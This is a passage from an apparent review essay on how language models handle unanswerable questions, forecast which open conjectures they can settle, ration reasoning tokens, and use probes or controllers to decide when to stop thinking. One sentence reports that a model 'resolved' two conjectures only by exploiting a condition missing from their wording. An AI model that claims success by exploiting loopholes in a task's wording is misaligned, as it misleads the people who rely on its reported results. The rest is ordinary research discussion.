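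The timings are only a rough guide to how much people thought. They include time spent typing an answer or an explanation of what was missing, and they are compatible with a difference of 10% to 20% in either direction. Participants had also seen examples of both types of question and had to classify each question before answering it. The models had at least a comparable warning, because their prompt said that information might be missing.

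### When filling a gap is reasonable

Refusing to answer can be unhelpful when any sensible listener would fill in the missing information. Someone who asks "Who is the prime minister?" probably means their own country's. Participants in the human study often answered questions labelled unanswerable by making such assumptions. The models were more likely to make up a typical number, such as how many students a campus has, and calculate with it. The objection is a good defence of the participants' assumptions but not of the models' made-up numbers.

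A test's result can depend on how much inference is allowed. In *Knowing What's Missing*, Jain and Garimella (2025) describe a system that proposes what a passage lacks and then checks whether it is absent. On FaithEval, a set of questions whose passages lack the exact answer, the system was right 57.6% of the time when the check accepted reasonable inferences. When they changed only the check to require an explicit statement, the figure rose to 90.2%.

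Two of the disputed questions show why neither standard is always best. The first is what teachers are at high risk of. The passage says that teachers face occupational stress, and most people would accept "stress" as the answer, but the benchmark treats the passage as insufficient because someone removed a sentence about burnout. The second is who owns the rail lines in Victoria, Australia. The passage lists the companies that run trains there, and the system inferred that they own the lines. This was plausible but wrong, because the deleted sentence said that the government owned them.

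A model can give a partial answer instead of guessing or refusing. It can tell the dog's owner that the dose is 5 milligrams for each kilogram of body weight and ask what the dog weighs. This does all the computation that the evidence allows and identifies the observation still needed. Whether to ask depends on how useful the information is and how hard it is to get, and with medicine the case for asking is strong. Tests would score such a reply differently. The judge in *AbstentionBench* accepts partial answers that point out what is missing, while the menu puzzles accept only a number or "Unknown".

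## Whether models foresee what more computation would settle

A question may contain everything needed to answer it and still take more work than a model can do. Open conjectures in mathematics are a hard test of whether a model can foresee this. The model can't recall the answer, because nobody has published one, and a computer can check any proof the model finds.

### Forecasts for 100 open conjectures

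In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. They told it to include only conjectures it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions. The model gave a probability of success for each. It then worked on the list for almost three weeks, with web access, mathematical software and parallel copies of itself.

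The main analysis excludes 13 of the conjectures. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, and three weren't clear true-or-false claims. The model answered the other two only by exploiting a condition missing from the wording. Its forecasts implied that it would resolve about 54 of the remaining 87, but it resolved 9.

| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average forecast | Resolved |
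|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The average forecast was 61.7%, but the success rate was 10.3%. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50% or the 0.09 from always forecasting 10%.

The forecasts were better at ranking the conjectures. A resolved conjecture had a higher forecast than an unresolved one about 71% of the time. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures that it had rated at 75% or more, but only 5 of the other 70.

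But the evidence for this ranking is thin. Five of the nine successes came from two groups of closely related problems, so the nine are not independent. When Khaitan and colleagues accounted for such groups, the 95% interval for the 71% figure ran from 41% to 91%, which includes chance. The model may also have worked harder on the conjectures it rated highly, which would have made its ranking look better.

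### Why the forecasts were too high

Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof. A reduction shows that a conjecture would follow from some other claim. For example, the model estimated an 85% chance of settling how many independent ways there are to shrink a certain curved surface. It proved that the answer would be four if two expressions had the right signs, but couldn't prove that they did. It also reduced the only conjecture it rated at 90% to inequalities that it never proved.

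Reducing a problem to one remaining step is progress, but that step may contain most of the difficulty, even when the problem looks nearly finished. The model has no record of how long such steps usually take. Some numerical evidence was also misleading, because margins that looked safe shrank to zero in extreme cases.

The way the model chose its problems probably exaggerates its overconfidence. If a forecaster's errors balance out over all the conjectures in a field, but it lists only those it rates above 50%, the list will include many it has overrated and leave out many it has underrated. The study therefore doesn't establish how far off the model would be on conjectures someone else had picked.

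Khaitan and colleagues also did not fix a budget or report how much work went into each problem. The forecasts were for one or two sessions, so any successes that took longer would make the forecasts look even worse. But some of the 78 failures may have had less than two full sessions of work. The study also covers only one model, which newer ones have since replaced.

### Being sure of an answer and being able to prove it

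The model forecast its chance of settling a conjecture, which is different from the chance that the conjecture is true. A mathematician might be 99% sure of a conjecture because a computer has checked a billion cases, yet see almost no chance of proving it. The same mathematician might have no idea whether a particular 30-digit number is prime, but be certain of finding out in a second. At least one of the model's nine successes was a disproof, so a high forecast was not a prediction that the conjecture was true.

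The spread of a model's later credence in a conjecture is r × p(1 − p), where p is its current credence and r is the chance that it settles the conjecture. At p = 0.5, the spread is 0.154 if r is the model's average forecast of 61.7%, but only 0.026 if r is its actual success rate. The model would have overestimated the effect of further thinking by a factor of about six. This is only an illustration, because Khaitan and colleagues didn't ask for the model's credence in the conjectures themselves.

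### Success rates at a known price

A forecast of success is easier to judge when it specifies a budget. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, with a spending cap on each. A model succeeded if it proved either the conjecture or its negation in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of the conjectures with a cap of $50 each. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a random subset of 100 with a cap of $200 each.

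These rates are much higher than the 10.3% in geometric analysis, but the problems are very different. The conjectures about integer sequences mostly involve elementary operations on whole numbers, and most have probably received little attention. An earlier team also used Gemini to select them as good candidates for automated proof.

The success rate rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. If a model resolves 44% of the conjectures with up to $200 spent on each, it would therefore resolve about 34% with up to $20. Of every 100 conjectures, 66 would remain unresolved after the first $20, and the next $180 would resolve 10 of those. So a conjecture still unresolved after $20 has about a 15% chance of being resolved with another $180. Performance profiles like this are used to decide when to stop an anytime algorithm, but this one is an average over many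 conjectures and can't identify which ones more spending would resolve.

Access to 476,000 mathematics papers did not change the models' success rate, so a lack of published results probably did not limit them on these problems.

Adamczewski didn't ask the models to forecast their own success. Asking them to do so at spending caps of, say, $5, $50 and $200 would avoid two weaknesses of the geometric analysis study, because the models wouldn't choose the problems and each forecast would refer to a fixed budget.

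### Dividing one budget between many questions

If a model can predict its own success, it should use those predictions to divide limited computation among several questions. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* with mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. The questions in each exam shared a single limit on reasoning tokens, and each showed how many points it was worth. The seven models, including two versions of DeepSeek V4, could answer in any order and skip questions.

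The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. Later questions got less effort, especially in longer exams, and the points a question was worth had almost no effect. The five smaller models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in 5-question exams, but on only 40% in 20-question exams.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues also estimated which questions each model should have attempted. They gave the model each question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens, and calculated the question's value by dividing its points by the tokens the model used. A 10-point question that took 2,000 tokens therefore had a higher value than a 15-point question that took 10,000. Questions the model got wrong had a value of zero.

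In ten-question exams, the models did no better than chance at choosing the questions that offered the best return per token. They used about 32% of their tokens on questions that the same model had failed with the large budget. One failure doesn't prove that the model couldn't answer a question, but using a third of the budget on such questions is hard to justify.

When told to plan their token use, the models spread their effort over more questions but didn't prioritize better. When the hardest questions came first and were worth the fewest points, the DeepSeek V4 models still scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easiest came first. All seven models did worse on the 20-question exams than when they got each question separately with an equal share of the tokens.

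These results show what models do, which may differ from what they could predict if asked. A model might be able to predict that it can't solve question 3 and work on it anyway, just as some models detect a missing premise and then answer. *TRIAGE* (2026) comes closer to testing foresight because it requires a model to commit to a plan for a set of tasks before attempting any of them. The model's score depends on how the plan turns out rather than on its stated confidence.

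### Training a model to predict its costs

In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to estimate, before starting on a problem, how many tokens the solution would take. The model first writes one of four labels. Three predict a solution of under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512. The fourth means the problem isn't worth attempting, and the model skips it.

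In the first stage of training, the model learned from examples whose labels matched the number of tokens that correct solutions had used. If several attempts at a problem had all failed, the problem was labelled as one to skip. In the second stage, the model practised on sets of three problems, with 1,024 tokens in total for each set. It earned a point for a problem only if both its answer and its token label were correct.

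With a budget of 512 tokens, the average score on sets that began with harder problems rose from 0.15 to 0.93 out of 3. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.49. The token-use labels were accurate 87% to 92% of the time.

Only part of this gain came from better rationing of tokens. The trained model scored about 0.49 points more than the original even with 4,096 tokens, a budget so large that raising it further would probably have helped neither version. The gain was 0.63 points at 1,024 tokens and 0.78 at 512. Training apparently also made the model better at solving the problems, and better rationing added to the gain when tokens were scarce.

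The labels' accuracy is also less impressive than it seems, because the model earns points for matching its prediction and so can learn to write to the length it predicted. It may also have learned to recognise where a problem came from, since the sets mixed primary-school word problems with harder competition questions, which differ in style as well as difficulty.

A further comparison suggests that the labels helped when the budget changed. Zhao, Tian and colleagues trained another version for correct answers alone, without labels. At 1,024 tokens, the budget used in training, it did slightly better than the version with labels, scoring 1.19 against 1.12 on the harder sets. At 512 tokens it did worse, scoring 0.68 against 0.93.

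Zhao, Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their model has to take the problems in a fixed order and can't return to one it has skipped. A person in an exam might work on a hard question for a minute before deciding whether to leave it, which would often inform the decision better than a guess based on reading the question.

### Stopping rules that read internal activity

A rule for when to stop reasoning can use what the model has found so far. In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained *probes*, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. After each step of a reasoning trace, one probe estimated the chance that the model's current answer was correct, and another estimated the chance that it matched the answer the model would give after using its whole budget. When the estimate passed a threshold, the software stopped the reasoning and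 asked for an answer.

In one trace, the model had to find the remainder when a large number is divided by 1,000. It reached the correct answer, 63, at step 38, and the second probe's estimate rose to 0.72. The estimate fell to 0.48 as the model rechecked its work, then rose to 0.99 when it reached 63 again. A threshold of 0.7 would have stopped the model at step 38, and a threshold of 0.9 at step 41.

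Wu and colleagues chose the threshold with a method related to conformal prediction, a family of techniques that use held-out examples to guarantee an error rate. They start with a cautious threshold and lower it gradually, counting the errors each one would have caused on a set of calibration problems. They stop when they can no longer rule out an error rate above the chosen tolerance. For example, with 1,000 calibration problems, a tolerance of 10% and a required confidence of 95%, a threshold passes only if it causes about 84 errors or fewer, because higher counts could too easily arise by luck from a true error rate of 10%.

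The guarantee holds only if new problems resemble the calibration problems. On problems from the same collection, the rules cut thinking tokens by up to 60% without losing accuracy. On three other sets of questions, they cut tokens by at most 20%.

The probe for correct answers was overconfident, partly because the tests included problems that the model never solved. The probe for unchanging answers was better calibrated, and training it didn't require knowing the correct answers. But it tended to save the most computation on problems that the model got wrong even when it reasoned at full length, so the user gets a wrong answer sooner, with nothing to distinguish it from a right one.

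### Adapting the rule to unfamiliar problems

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Reasoning Calibration*, update the probe as it goes through a trace. After each step at which the reasoning continues, the software adjusts the probe slightly towards "not finished yet", so a later step has to differ from the earlier ones to get a high score. The table compares this probe with a fixed one, both used to detect correct answers, at an error tolerance of 10%.

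| Test problems | Fixed probe: steps saved | Fixed probe: errors | Adapting probe: steps saved | Adapting probe: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training set | 38.0% | 10.5% | 47.5% | 11.0% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 24.8% | 0.8% | 63.7% | 2.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 64.3% | 27.0% | 71.5% | 30.0% |
| AIME 2026 | 14.7% | 5.0% | 19.8% | 5.0% |

Another version of the adapting probe saved 67.0% of the computation on MATH-500. So on unfamiliar mathematics, the adapting probe saved more computation and usually kept errors within the tolerance. On GPQA, every version stopped too early too often, with errors of 21% to 33%. The savings there look large only because the rule cut off reasoning the model still needed.

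Zhou and colleagues left out every problem for which the full trace never reached a correct answer. They reasoned that such a problem ends in a wrong answer wherever the rule stops. That makes sense for measuring the harm done by stopping early, but the resulting error rates are lower than a user would experience. If a model never solves 40% of the questions and the rule causes errors on 10% of the rest, the user gets wrong answers to 46% of all the questions.

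Leaving these problems out also hides how the rule behaves when a model is stuck, which is where a good rule could save the most computation. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) adds a second threshold for this case. The first threshold stops the model when it has probably found the answer, and the second stops it when it probably won't find the answer within its maximum budget. Users can set the rate of mistakes they will accept.

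*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) separates deciding when to stop from deciding whether to show the user an answer. The model works within a fixed budget, and a second rule withholds its answer if the probabilities of the answer's tokens are too low. This limits how often users see wrong answers. But a withheld answer could mean that the model needed more tokens or the question lacked a necessary fact, and the user would want to know which.

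### Separate controllers

Two studies from September 2026 used a separate controller to decide on further thinking. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, by Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), "workers" attempt parts of a task while a controller reviews the results, lists possible next steps and judges which are worth taking with the remaining budget. The workers and the controller use the same underlying model, and the controller's calls count against the budget.

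In one test, the system had to rebuild a computer program from its documentation. It could run the original but not see its code. Using GPT-5.5 and up to 1,200 model calls, the system passed 71.5% of the hidden checks. A simpler agent, which chose each step in a single call, passed 63.7%. It stopped after using about 18% of its allowance, although the same model with better control could have used the rest productively.

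Continuing for longer doesn't always help much. With Opus 4.8, the simpler agent roughly doubled its calls when its allowance grew from 400 to 1,200, but its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%. The system with the controller scored 56.6% at the smaller allowance, because the extra deliberation used up calls, and 67.2% at the larger one. How much more computation helps therefore depends on how the system would use it, and a forecast for one system may be wrong for another built on the same model.

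The controller was sometimes much better than the workers at recognising correct work. On hard proofs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the workers' confidence ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 55% of the time, barely better than chance, while the controller's verdicts did so 88% of the time. The gap was smaller with the other two models. Dahal and colleagues didn't test the controller's foresight, because they didn't compare its estimates of how useful a step would be with what the step achieved.

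Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, trained a controller with 4 billion parameters to supervise a different model. At paragraph breaks, the controller either lets the model continue or tells it to be brief, skip unnecessary steps, or finish. On four sets of mathematics and science questions, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.0%, and it wrote 47% fewer tokens. The controller also worked with models not used in its training. For example, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 74.1% with 54% fewer tokens.

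Larger general-purpose models were worse at this job than the trained controller. When GPT-5.6 Luna acted as the controller, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.2% to 76.4%, whereas the trained controller raised it to 88.0%. GPT-5.6 Luna often told the model to shorten its reasoning on hard problems. A model can evidently be good at mathematics and still misjudge how much thinking another model needs.

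The training reward gave the controller no incentive to abandon hopeless problems. With the standard settings, a correct answer earned between 1 and 1.5 points, with more for shorter traces. A wrong answer lost 1 point, whether the trace ended after 500 tokens or 10,000. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, the controller prompted the model to finish at only 5% of the breaks, compared with 15% on the easiest. Continuing is sensible when the model can eventually solve the problem, as it could for most of these, but it would waste computation on problems the model can't solve. Wen and colleagues could correct this by deducting slightly more for longer failed traces, though too large a deduction would encourage the controller to give up early.

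### Solved, stuck or unanswerable

A model's answer may stop changing because the model has solved the problem, because it is repeating the same reasoning, or because the question leaves out a necessary fact. A probe that detects only whether the answer has stopped changing will give the same reading in all three cases. If someone asks how a coin will land tomorrow and the model says "heads" throughout, a perfect probe would correctly stop it at the first step, even though "heads" is still a guess.

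Adding a reliable estimate of whether the answer is correct would show which problems are solved, but not whether an unsolved problem needs more computation or more information.

| Situation | Will the answer change within the budget? | Is the current answer probably right? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | No | Yes | Give the answer |
| Close to a solution | Yes | No | Keep thinking |
| Too long for this budget | No | No | Allow more computation or skip it |
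| Necessary fact missing | No | No | Ask for the fact |

The last two rows have the same readings but call for different actions. The second threshold in *Conformal Thinking* doesn't distinguish them either, since it concerns only whether the model will succeed within its maximum budget. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity might provide a third signal that does. The classifiers that Liu, Liu and colleagues trained could usually separate answerable mathematics problems from unanswerable ones by the end of a trace, but none of the stopping rules described here includes one.

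Even with all three signals, a rule could mistake a problem that is about to be solved for one that is stuck, since a proof may depend on an idea found late in the search. The probe for unchanging answers is trained only on what happens up to the maximum budget, so it has no examples of answers that would have changed soon afterwards. For an open conjecture, the doubt can last indefinitely because, as Adamczewski notes, the conjecture might be independent of Lean's axioms, and a failed $200 attempt would not reveal this.

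To test a rule on ordinary questions, researchers could include all four situations in its calibration and test sets: problems that a model solves with 2,000 tokens, problems that it solves only with 50,000, and copies of both with a necessary fact removed. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, the rule would have to determine whether the model answers, requests a larger budget or requests the missing fact. Researchers would need to count each type of mistake separately, because a rule that always led to a request for a larger budget would be right about the long problems but would waste 40,000 tokens on every question with a missing fact.
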